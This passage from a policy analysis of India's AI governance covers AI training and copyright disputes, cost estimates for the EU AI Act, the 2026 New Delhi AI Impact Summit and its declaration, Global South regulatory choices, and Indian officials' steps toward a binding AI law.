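Creators have reasons to object too. SFLC.in's *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* criticises the plan because creators could not opt out of training and because it ignores open licences, under which people share their work on condition that others do the same. A programmer who publishes code under such a licence may care far more about that condition than about a small royalty.

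The committee had promised a second paper, on who owns AI-generated material, within two months. It was still not ready in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act before anyone had to pay under the plan.

### The Delhi High Court's ruling for OpenAI

Meanwhile, a court had to apply the existing law. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024 for using its articles to train and run ChatGPT. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to order OpenAI to stop using the articles while the case continues.

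Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains that storing an article on a computer counts as reproducing it, even if the developer later deletes the copy, so OpenAI needed an exception. India's Copyright Act allows fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research". The judge applied this exception in two steps.

1. The purpose had to fit. He held that "private" can include a company's closed internal use, that research need not be human, and that a commercial aim does not rule out the exception.
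2. The dealing had to be fair. He found no evidence that OpenAI had used the articles for anything but training or that ANI had lost subscribers, and he thought the public benefits considerable.

The claim about ChatGPT's answers failed for lack of evidence. ANI's examples dated from after the models were trained, so they probably came from live web searches, and they were not close copies of ANI's articles.

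The first step interprets the statute very broadly, since few people would describe training a product with many millions of users as private use. ANI argues in its appeal that Indian law allows only specific exceptions and does not permit commercial use on this scale (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026). The appeal judges listed the case for further hearing on 5 December.

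The ruling is also provisional, and it covers only articles that anyone could read free on ANI's website. The judge did not decide whether developers may use pirated or paywalled copies, and he left for trial the question of whether the models had memorised ANI's work.

The judge's policy reasoning probably matters more for Indian developers. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* quotes the judge's view that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if it "would require licenses from multiple sources". This is a good argument against individual licences but a weak one against the DPIIT committee's plan, which would need only one licence. The judge also held it against ANI that it had not blocked OpenAI's web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. In practice, this pushes Indian publishers towards the kind of opt-out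 that the committee had just rejected.

### Opt-outs in the EU and fair use in the US

Under a 2019 EU copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining unless the copyright holder has opted out. For work published online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Research organisations may ignore the opt-out. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that covers finding and respecting opt-outs.

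A European developer can therefore train a model on a blog without paying, unless the blogger has opted out. This rule is lighter than the Indian committee's plan, at least for the developer. But in November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, whose models had memorised song lyrics and reproduced them in response to simple prompts. The court held that the mining exception does not cover this.

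Some Europeans would prefer a system closer to the one India plans. In a study for the European Parliament, the economist Christian Peukert favoured a compulsory licence with a royalty set by a regulator. He argued that voluntary licensing risks high costs and too little data, according to PYMNTS.

American law has neither an opt-out nor a compulsory licence for AI training. Courts decide case by case whether a use is fair, looking mainly at its purpose and at the harm to the market for the original. In February 2025 a judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's legal summaries to build its search tool. In June 2025 a judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, about $3,000 per book. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge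 in the same court ruled for Meta, but only because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market.

The US Copyright Office recommended in May 2025 that the government let licensing markets develop on their own rather than introduce compulsory licences, according to AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025).

| Place | May a developer train without permission? | Can the copyright holder refuse? | Who gets paid? |
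|---|---|---|---|
| India, interim ruling | Yes, on the facts of the ANI case | In practice, by blocking crawlers | Nobody |
| India, committee's plan | Yes, with lawful access | No | Authors who register |
| EU | Yes, if the holder has not opted out | Yes | Holders who opt out and sell a licence |
| US | If a court finds the use fair | By blocking crawlers or suing | Holders who sell a licence, win or settle |

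If Parliament adopted the committee's plan, India would have the heaviest payment obligation of the three. The start-up in Chennai might still prefer it to American law, because a predictable 2% is easier to plan for than a small chance of a billion-dollar settlement, which only a large company can survive.

### Estimates of what the AI Act costs

Economists tried to estimate the cost of the AI Act as soon as the European Commission proposed it in 2021. The Commission itself estimated that, for an average high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop, meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The total would be 5% to 9% of the development cost. The Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk.

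The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, came to a much higher figure a few months later. It expected the Act to cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and estimated that a company with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system.

Much of the gap comes from the cost of the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs, a set of documented procedures for design, testing and correcting faults. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the Center counted the cost of setting one up, while the Commission left it out because it reasoned that most companies making AI already had one. The figures originally came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study. CEPS (2021) put the cost at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company starting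 from nothing, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance.

Each assumption is right for some companies. A maker of medical scanners has had such procedures for decades. A start-up with 12 employees and one hiring product probably has none, and would pay between €550,000 and €690,000 over five years. A larger company could spread the same sum over ten products and pay a tenth as much for each. This difference is a good reason for the simplified requirements that small firms get.

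The total also depends on how many systems are high-risk. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute in Munich assessed 106 AI systems that companies use. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not classify the other 40%. If half of the unclear cases were high-risk, the share would rise to 38%, and the Commission's range would be far too low.

Later estimates come mostly from industry. The Parliament Magazine's opinion article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* uses the 2021 total in its headline and cites a German AI Association figure of €300,000 a year, about two-thirds of it for certification. All of these figures are forecasts. Nobody can measure what companies actually spend on the high-risk duties until those duties apply, which the Digital Omnibus has delayed until December 2027.

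### Studies of the EU's data protection law

To measure the effects of regulation, researchers have turned to the GDPR. It is an imperfect substitute for the AI Act, but it has been in force since May 2018, which is long enough to study.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the US before and after that date. Their 2018 working paper found that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the US, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. Their data covered only a few months after the change, so some investors may have been waiting. If others moved their money from European start-ups to American ones, the comparison counts that money twice, as a loss in Europe and a gain in the US.

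Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied new products using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. The study has no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law, so other changes in Google's store at the time could account for part of these declines. Some of the lost apps may have made their money by selling personal data, which the law was meant to discourage.

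Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) did the study most relevant to AI, because they measured how companies use data and computing. Using seven years of records from a large cloud provider, they found that after the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing. They calculated that the law was equivalent to a 20% increase in the cost of data.

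Together, these studies are strong evidence that data regulation has economic costs. But it would be a mistake to apply their percentages to the AI Act, because the GDPR covers nearly every company that handles personal data, while the AI Act's heavy duties cover a minority of AI systems. The studies also measure costs to business and leave out most benefits to the public.

They may be more relevant to India's data protection act, which is lighter than the GDPR in several respects but also requires consent for many uses of data. Indian AI firms could therefore face some of these costs even if Parliament never passes an AI law.

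### Surveys of firms

Survey results are mixed, partly because they depend on whom researchers ask and how. In late 2022 appliedAI and several start-up associations surveyed 113 European AI start-ups about the proposed AI Act. Half expected it to slow innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU. The companies were making predictions about an unfinished law and had an interest in a lighter one, and they could say they were considering a move without committing to it.

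In a larger survey for the European Commission in early 2020, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 9,640 European businesses of all kinds about rules and other obstacles to using AI. The most common obstacle was difficulty hiring people with the right skills, which 57% mentioned, followed by the cost of buying the technology at 52%. About a third mentioned liability for damage. Most of these firms would use AI rather than develop it, so the survey is better evidence about adoption than about building new models.

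### Capital, computing power and skills

Comparing countries does not reliably isolate the effect of rules. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and $1.2 billion in India. Neither country had a general AI law that year, so the absence of one cannot explain the ninety-fold difference. America's deep capital markets and large technology companies are more likely explanations.

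AI use also varies widely within the EU. In 2025, according to the EU's statistics office, 42% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 5% in Romania, although the same AI Act applies in both countries. Romanian firms have less money to spend and more trouble finding skilled staff, and repealing the Act would not solve either problem.

India's government often cites another Stanford measure, which ranks the country third in the world for AI activity. China comes second, although it requires companies to register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch. The ranking combines dozens of indicators such as research papers, hiring and investment, so a large country can do well on it under almost any kind of regulation.

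Such indices have technical problems too. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) tests whether venture capital leads to more AI hiring a year later. It finds a link only after allowing for fixed differences between countries and between years, and finds none in industry data. Its investment figures also depend on which countries are included. Infrastructure seemed to take 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but the share fell to 28% when the calculation covered only EU member states. If researchers struggle to show that venture capital leads to hiring, they will find it much harder to detect the effect of a non-binding guideline.

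A shortage of skills may be the more urgent problem for India. IAPP cites a Nasscom study that rated nearly 70% of the country's early-career technology workers as proficient with AI tools, but found that only about 23% had the deeper skills needed to build and supervise AI systems. An AI law would increase demand for these more skilled workers because companies would need them for testing and documentation, but the shortage already exists.

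### What nobody has measured in India

No study has yet measured whether India's light-touch policy increased investment, new products or the use of AI. The effect of the Guidelines would be hard to isolate. They changed no company's legal duties in November 2025, so there is no clear before and after, and they apply to every sector, so there is no obvious comparison group. The Mission's subsidies also grew over the same period, so they could account for some of any increase.

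Researchers have also not measured what Indian firms spend to comply with the rules that already apply to AI, or how many harmful systems reached the market because no rule stopped them. Without a count of those systems, even a proven gain in investment would not show that the policy was worth it.

India's narrow binding rules would be easier to study. The securities regulator made brokers responsible for their AI tools in February 2025, while banks had no identical rule. Researchers could compare how quickly the two groups adopted AI before and after that date, and whether customer complaints changed. They could also study the effects of the data protection act, most of whose duties start in May 2027, if someone starts collecting data on Indian start-ups before then.

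## Offering India's approach to the Global South

India was recommending its approach to other countries before anyone had measured whether it worked at home. A commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued that India's "pro-innovation and welfare-based approach to AI" was valuable for developing countries. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* made the same claim in a single sentence, saying that "India's balanced approach to AI governance could benefit countries in the Global South", but gave no reasons there and named no country.

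### Three different offers

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first global AI summit in a developing country. Indian officials used it to promote digital public infrastructure, wider access to computing power and models, and India's approach to regulating AI. A country could adopt any one of these without the others.

The regulatory approach is the easiest to copy. A government could publish seven principles and a list of voluntary measures within months. Their effect would depend on the country's existing consumer, banking and data protection laws, and on who enforces them.

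Digital public infrastructure costs more, but India has built it. The Guidelines committee argued that AI services are often too expensive to deploy at scale in countries with little infrastructure, and that shared public systems can lower the cost. For example, a farm ministry offering advice and crop insurance through a chatbot could use the country's existing digital ID and payment systems to check who is insured and pay claims. In his foreword to the Guidelines, S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, called India's digital platforms a "globally replicable model". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* recommends extending the idea to AI itself, with datasets and models as shared public resources.

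The offer of computing power and models is the vaguest. According to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* (2026), Kavita Bhatia, the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, and Anurag Deb, a policy adviser there, argued in an op-ed that developing countries need wider access to computing and data to move from "AI takers" to "AI makers". India has spare subsidised processors, but the government plans to let suppliers sell that capacity abroad at commercial rates.

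### Modi's M.A.N.A.V. speech

Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented India's vision on 19 February under the acronym M.A.N.A.V., from the Hindi word for "human". In the official transcript, PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the letters stand for ethics, accountability, national sovereignty, access for everyone, and legitimacy. Modi explained accountability as "transparent rules and robust oversight", and sovereignty as people owning the data they produce.

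These are values rather than a regulatory approach. A supporter of the EU's AI Act could accept all five, and Modi never mentioned the Guidelines. His remark about data is also hard to reconcile with the copyright plan a government committee had published two months earlier, under which authors could not stop AI companies from training on their work.

Modi's most specific request on regulation was for global labelling standards. He compared labels on AI-generated content to nutrition labels on food, in a speech given the day before India's own labelling rules took effect. He also said that any AI model that succeeds in India "can be deployed globally". By "model" he meant a product, and he then invited companies to develop their products in India and sell them to the world. The speech therefore promoted Indian technology more than Indian regulation.

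### What the declaration commits countries to

News reports give different totals for the countries and organisations that endorsed the summit's declaration, because more countries joined after the summit closed. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The 91 were 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

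The United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel all endorsed it, as did all 27 EU member states. Most of India's neighbours also endorsed it, along with Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Egypt. Nigeria, South Africa and Pakistan were not among the 91 endorsers.

This was much broader support than the previous summit won in Paris in 2025. There, 61 countries signed and the US and Britain refused, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). But the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) commits its signatories to very little. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. The signatories promise to "work to foster shared understanding", and the text contains no deadlines, sums of money or reporting duties.

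For most of the summit's initiatives, the signatories only "take note", which in diplomatic language means neither approval nor rejection. They include:

- a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to computing and other basic resources
- the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one country to another
- a network of institutions that use AI in science
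- principles and a playbook on retraining workers

The declaration does not commit its signatories to formally adopting frameworks, although Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, says they made that commitment. Nor does it oblige India or anyone else to supply processors. The Charter, the closest thing to a promise of computing power, is "voluntary and non-binding". The Paris summit, by contrast, produced a $400 million investment in Current AI, a public-interest AI initiative.

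The declaration, which India and the EU both signed, does not mention India's regulatory approach, the Guidelines or their seven sutras. Its "three Sutras" are the summit's own themes of people, planet and progress. It comes closest to India's policy in the section on secure and trusted AI, where the signatories recognise the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". An Indian official could read this as support for the Guidelines, while a European one could argue that the AI Act is an appropriate policy framework.

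India may have set out its regulatory ideas more fully in a separate Guidance Note on AI Governance, listed in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*. This is probably the "voluntary guidance note" that the declaration mentions alongside the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of safety tools and benchmarks. AI companies also announced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). These covered sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Better testing in Tamil or Swahili would be useful to countries that cannot do it themselves, but they have no way to make the companies do it.

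Some critics thought the summit served the Global South poorly. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, point to a continuing trend of poorer countries offering their resources, land and populations to help AI companies expand. This is a fair criticism of the investment deals, but it applies less well to the declaration, which gives companies no new rights.

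### What other countries took up

Digital public infrastructure has the clearest record of adoption, most of it from before the summit. The International Institute of Information Technology in Bengaluru developed MOSIP, free software for national ID systems, and the Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia use it. India has also signed agreements with about twenty countries to share its digital systems. These projects concern identity, payments and data exchange, so adopting them does not show that a country approves of India's AI policy.

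It is unclear whether any government has based an AI law or policy on the Guidelines since February. Good evidence would be a text that cites them or copies something distinctive, such as the seven sutras or the techno-legal approach. A preference for voluntary rules would be weak evidence, because a government could just as well be following countries that had that preference before India. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, and Japan's AI law of May 2025 has no penalties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) groups India with these two countries because none of them requires developers to evaluate their models.

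Targeted rules against deepfakes also existed elsewhere before India had them. In May 2025, nine months before India adopted its labelling rules, Bangladesh made it a crime to use digital tools, explicitly including AI, to create or spread certain harmful content.

India's neighbours would be the most natural adopters of its approach. Mohanty calls the region "a critical site for shaping inclusive AI governance" in *AI Governance In South Asia*, a study of India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan. All five countries endorsed the declaration, but that is little indication of the laws they will pass.

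Countries can cooperate with India without adopting light AI rules. At the summit, Brazil's technology ambassador, Eugênio Vargas Garcia, called on developing countries to "come together, like India and Brazil". Garcia expected the two governments to discuss the need to strengthen AI regulation during an upcoming state visit, according to The Secretariat's *Whose Responsibility Is Responsible AI?* (2026).

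### Countries that chose binding rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026), less than a month before the summit. South Korea is too rich to count as part of the Global South, but its law is an obvious alternative to India's approach for other Asian governments. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI. "High-impact" systems, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, need risk management and human oversight.

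The Korean law is much milder than the AI Act. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. From May 2027, an Indian company that fails to report a data breach could face a penalty roughly a thousand times as large, so a general AI law can be lighter in practice than a narrow law.

Brazil's bill is closer to the European model. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 bans some uses of AI, sets duties for high-risk systems and gives people the right to have a decision explained, to contest it and to have a human review it. Fines could reach 2% of turnover, capped at R$50 million per violation. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, which sent it to a special committee. It is unclear whether the Chamber has voted on it since. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) presents Brazil's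 policy as a rights-based alternative from the Global South, and as evidence that strict regulation does not have to come from rich countries.

Peru moved before its larger neighbour, with a decree in September 2025 that bans AI that manipulates people and classifies some uses as high-risk, including hiring, education and access to essential services. High-risk uses require a prior assessment of their effects on human rights. The Pune company that sells hiring software would face AI-specific duties in Peru that it does not have in India.

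Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code, also from 2025, lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did South Korea and Brazil.

These countries may be part of a wider pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* identifies four jurisdictions outside the EU whose drafts would require developers to evaluate their models, assess systemic risks and report incidents. Three of the four are in the lower half of its ranking, while countries with more developed AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules. The sample of twenty is too small to show whether a weak industry leads to strict rules. One plausible explanation is that a country with no domestic AI developers has fewer companies lobbying against strict rules.

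### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on developing countries. Researchers in 135 countries and jurisdictions answered up to 382 questions about laws, policies and government programmes, and other reviewers checked their answers. Each country gets a score out of 100, with 60% based on government policy and its implementation, 30% on general conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% on civil-society activity. The index deducts up to 10% for credible evidence that the government has used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass facial recognition.

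Global South countries have been writing a lot of AI policy. Their frameworks covered an average of 4.7 of the index's 17 policy areas, up from 2.5 in the first edition. But 78% of this coverage was non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. Adams and colleagues also found signs that governments were carrying out their frameworks, such as an oversight body or a training programme, in 45% of cases in the South and 66% in the North.

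Much of the gap in binding rules comes from one law, the EU's AI Act. The researchers counted 76 cases, 67 of them in the North, in which a policy area gained binding coverage between the two editions. They attribute 51 of the 67 to the AI Act, which counts separately for each member state and each policy area. Without it, the North would have 16 cases and the South nine. Few governments outside the EU passed binding AI rules in this period.

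The same data make it harder to credit India with the spread of light rules. About three-quarters of the AI frameworks that governments approved between November 2023 and September 2025 were non-binding, and India released the Guidelines only afterward. Voluntary rules were already the norm in the Global South when India began to recommend them.

| Country | Score | Rank | Main AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
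| Brazil | 63.3 | 11 | National strategy; binding bill in the lower house at last report |
| Kyrgyzstan | 51.6 | 31 | Binding digital code |
| Peru | 50.1 | 34 | Binding decree |
| South Korea | 47.7 | 37 | Binding act, in force since January 2026 |
| Singapore | 45.2 | 40 | Voluntary frameworks |
| India | 41.8 | 46 | Guidelines and narrow binding rules, mostly issued after the data end |

India's score is above the global average of about 35. It would have been nearly 45 without the deduction for risky government uses of AI. The index deducts 7% when researchers document two kinds of such use, as it did for India. The score leaves out the Guidelines and the 2026 deepfake rules because the data end on 30 September 2025.

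The ranking cannot show that binding rules work better, because the index awards more points for a binding framework than for a voluntary one. A country can therefore gain points by passing a strict law that it barely enforces. The implementation figures are more useful, but they also include fairly weak evidence. Seventy countries ran training courses or workshops as part of their frameworks, while only 28 had an independent oversight body.

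### Whether weak regulators need lighter rules

The usual argument for light rules in poorer countries is that these countries lack the staff to enforce heavy ones. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes concerns that laws modelled on the EU's do not fit the enforcement capacity, economies and social norms of developing countries. Even the EU was not ready to enforce its high-risk duties on time, and few countries in Africa or South Asia have more inspectors or standards experts than Germany. A law that nobody enforces also does some harm, because honest companies pay to comply while others ignore it.

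A weak regulator can also be an argument for binding rules. Voluntary commitments work best under the threat of stricter rules, as Mohanty found in India, and where the regulator is weak, a company that breaks its promises has little to fear from the government. A binding right lets the person harmed, or an organisation acting for them, go to court without waiting for the regulator to act.

In Kenya, for example, the High Court stopped the rollout of a new digital ID card in October 2021 because the government had not done the impact assessment that the country's data protection act requires. The data protection office was only about a year old at the time. But the case depended on an independent court and a civil-society group able to sue, and not every country has both.

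The argument for binding rights is more convincing for simple rules than for complex ones. Fully checking a hiring system's training data takes specialists, but a clerk with a file can apply a rule that nobody loses food rations until an official has reviewed the software's finding. Such a rule would have helped the family in Telangana whose ration card the state cancelled because of a software error. Colombia adopted another fairly simple measure in 2025, a binding directive that requires public bodies to publish the purpose, data and developer of the algorithms they use. A government with few inspectors could reasonably copy rules like these and leave out the EU's conformity assessments.

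Low capacity is only one reason for voluntary rules. In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that many Global South governments lack bargaining power because they depend on foreign technology they cannot yet replace. If Dhar is right, training more officials will not be enough. Several small countries would have to negotiate with AI companies together, and the index recommends this kind of cooperation.

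### What makes India hard to copy

India has more bargaining power than most of the countries it advises. A platform that ignored India's two-hour removal deadline would risk losing access to a market of 1.4 billion people. If The Gambia, with fewer than three million people, passed the same rule, platforms could ignore it. The Gambia's online protection policy for children and other vulnerable groups gives duties to internet providers and mobile networks as well as content developers. This makes sense because the government can enforce rules on companies that operate inside the country.

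India's economy also makes it easier to put off a general law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes India's choice to its large consumer market, which it wants to grow, and its services sector, which adopts the standards required to sell abroad. An Indian software exporter may therefore follow European rules whether or not India's Parliament passes its own. A country that mainly imports AI benefits less, because its companies have fewer foreign customers asking for audits.

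The techno-legal approach is even harder to transfer. It relies on systems such as Aadhaar, which covers more than 1.3 billion people, and UPI, which handles over 20 billion payments a month. Free software like MOSIP reduces the cost of building something similar, but a country also needs reliable records, connectivity and a way to correct mistakes. *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026), a case study of Nigeria, warns that international frameworks may not work there because the country lacks widespread technological infrastructure, a concern that applies to Indian frameworks as much as to European ones.

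Courts may also insist on stronger legal limits than India has. In 2019 Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down a law that made a national digital ID compulsory. The chief justice drew heavily on an Indian dissent in which Justice D. Y. Chandrachud had found Aadhaar, India's digital ID system, unconstitutional.

The sector regulators are probably the hardest part to copy. India has the Reserve Bank to oversee AI in banking, yet India's regulatory capacity is still limited. A government that adopts the Guidelines without comparable regulators would get the principles and voluntary measures, but not the institutions meant to step in when these fail.

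## Deciding when voluntary rules should become law

India's Guidelines say that as the industry matures, "some of these voluntary measures may be converted into mandatory ...", which existing regulators would enforce. Seven months after the Guidelines came out, the IT minister called for a new AI law, but the reasons he and his officials gave had little to do with the industry's maturity.

### The missing trigger

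The *India AI Governance Guidelines* describe several routes to binding rules. Sector regulators could make individual voluntary measures compulsory. Parliament could add rights or duties, such as a right to move personal data between services, to existing laws that fail to deal with a new risk. The action plan's long-term tasks also include drafting "new laws based on emerging risks and capabilities".

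The committee did not set a measurable trigger for any of these routes, such as how many companies must ignore a measure, or how much harm must occur, before a regulator should step in. It did ask companies to present evidence from voluntary measures in a form that regulators and ordinary users can understand, and it wanted continuing study of the effects.

Suppose 100 lenders promise to test their loan models for bias every year and publish the results, and after two years 40 have done so. Officials who prefer voluntary rules can cite the 40 that published without a legal duty, and those who want a law can cite the 60 that broke their promise. The officials would have less to argue about if the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) had announced at the start that testing would become compulsory unless 80 lenders published results within two years. The lenders would also have had a better reason to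 keep their promise. However, they could meet a numerical target with superficial tests, and the RBI would need to remain free to act earlier if a model did serious damage.

The EU has a more definite procedure. The AI Act requires the European Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year. The Commission can add a use in one of the eight listed areas if it is at least as risky as the uses already there, and must consider, among other factors, whether it has already caused harm. This still takes judgement, but the Commission has to decide regularly and by published criteria. India's committee recommended periodic reviews but set no dates for them.

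### Official statements from December 2025 to July 2026

On 16 December 2025, six weeks after the launch of the Guidelines, MeitY secretary S. Krishnan said the government was unlikely to introduce a standalone AI law at that stage and would instead use the data protection act and intellectual property law, according to Singh's *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (2025). Three days later, the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not yet need a single law covering all sectors, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

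The first clear sign of change came on 11 June 2026, when Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that "the world of AI is very different" from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the Information Technology Act. IAPP reports him as saying that India needs a new law specific to AI. DT Next, a Chennai newspaper, reports the weaker claim that a new legal framework "may be required". IAPP also pointed out that the government might include AI in its long-planned replacement of the Information Technology Act, so even a call for a new AI law did not necessarily mean a separate statute.

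Krishnan was more specific at a Confederation of Indian Industry cybersecurity event on 3 July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026). He said existing law had been adequate for the first problems with deepfakes, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". When reporters asked when a law would come out, he replied that officials could prepare a draft but that he could not comment on the timing.

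On 9 July he went further and said the government would consult different groups and begin drafting, IAPP reports. Later that month he described the aim as "a well-calibrated set of rules" with safeguards that AI platforms must follow, and warned that "it will take some time". India had already exchanged notes on regulation with the EU and with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI infrastructure, according to Prokerala.

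### The consultation paper and its delay

At the Indian launch of the World Bank's annual development report on 8 October, Vaishnaw said, "I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper," and promised it within a month. Taken literally, his words mean he had not yet asked for the paper, although Krishnan had announced three months earlier that drafting would begin.

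The consultation paper would concentrate on safety, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Vaishnaw also listed deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, other harm to users, and training for workers. He said that law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed "a techno-legal solution". Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) also describes the paper as the foundation of a techno-legal framework. But Vaishnaw also said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for these risks. Companies could read that as a promise of more self-regulation or as a warning that they will be held liable for harm.

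On 23 October Vaishnaw said the risks of AI now warranted a law, and that the paper would appear in the coming weeks. The next day Mathrubhumi, a Malayalam-language newspaper, also reported that consultations would begin within weeks. Vaishnaw urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but did not say what duties they might face.

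The month ended on 8 November without a paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper also mentioned global concerns about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Those findings are a fair reason to add a chapter now, but they do not explain why the paper was not ready in early November.

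MeitY's reason for the delay could also justify waiting indefinitely, because developers release stronger models every few months. In a consultation paper, the ministry only has to ask questions, so it can describe a fast-moving problem before solving it. It could have published the parts on liability and deepfakes on time and asked about frontier models later.

A month or two matters little compared with the time a law would take. Parliament passed the data protection act in August 2023, and most of its duties start in May 2027, 45 months later. If Parliament passed an AI law in December 2027 and the government put it into force at the same pace, companies would have to comply from September 2031. The government can move faster, as it did with the deepfake rules, but those amended existing rules and did not need a new act.

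### The officials' reasons and the evidence

Vaishnaw's first argument was that the Information Technology Act is old. The Guidelines committee had made the same point in 2025 and recommended amending the act. The act was no more outdated in June 2026 than in December 2025, when the government saw no need for a separate law.

Newer evidence concerned cybersecurity. In early June the RBI told banks and other firms it supervises to assess, by 30 June, how well prepared they were for cyber risks from frontier AI, and required each firm's board to approve the assessment. On 5 June an RBI deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, confirmed that the government was talking with the RBI and other regulators about "Mythos-class" models, meaning models about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Vaishnaw's interview took place a few days later, so he probably knew about the concern.

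The RBI's action can be used to argue for or against new law. It shows that a sector regulator could respond within weeks under its existing powers. But the RBI could only tell banks to strengthen their defences. It could not require the developer of a dangerous model to test it or to warn anyone in India, and hospitals and small manufacturers have no regulator as strong as the RBI to push them to act. A legal duty on developers would address these gaps.

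Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, gives cyber threats and deepfakes as the background to Krishnan's remarks in July. Reporters at the cybersecurity event asked Krishnan about a ransomware group that had allegedly stolen Apple's product details from Tata Electronics. That case does little to support an AI law, because the incident had already reached CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, under existing arrangements, and the reports do not link the alleged theft to AI.

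Later figures looked more alarming. In its 2026 report on data breaches, IBM put the average cost of a breach in India at ₹255 million, up 15.9% in a year, and classified 26% of malicious breaches as AI-generated. These figures probably came too late to influence Krishnan's statements in early July. The same report also found that organisations using AI and automation extensively in their security had average breach costs of ₹213 million, compared with ₹316 million for those without it. Richer firms with better security teams may account for some of that gap, and IBM sells security products, but the comparison supports adopting AI at least as much as restricting it.

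The binding rules on deepfakes were less than four months old in June, and the government had published little about how well they worked. Courts were still ordering removals under existing law, and on 1 July the Delhi High Court ordered five posts with fake or altered images of the member of Parliament Raghav Chadha taken down. In a more serious failure, investigators found paid advertisements on Meta's platforms that involved child sexual abuse material, and later research found AI-generated abusive advertisements there even after MeitY had sent the company a notice. Such material was already illegal, so the case shows a need for stronger enforcement. A new statute would help only if it gave an authority better tools, such as fines or the power to inspect a platform's advertising checks.

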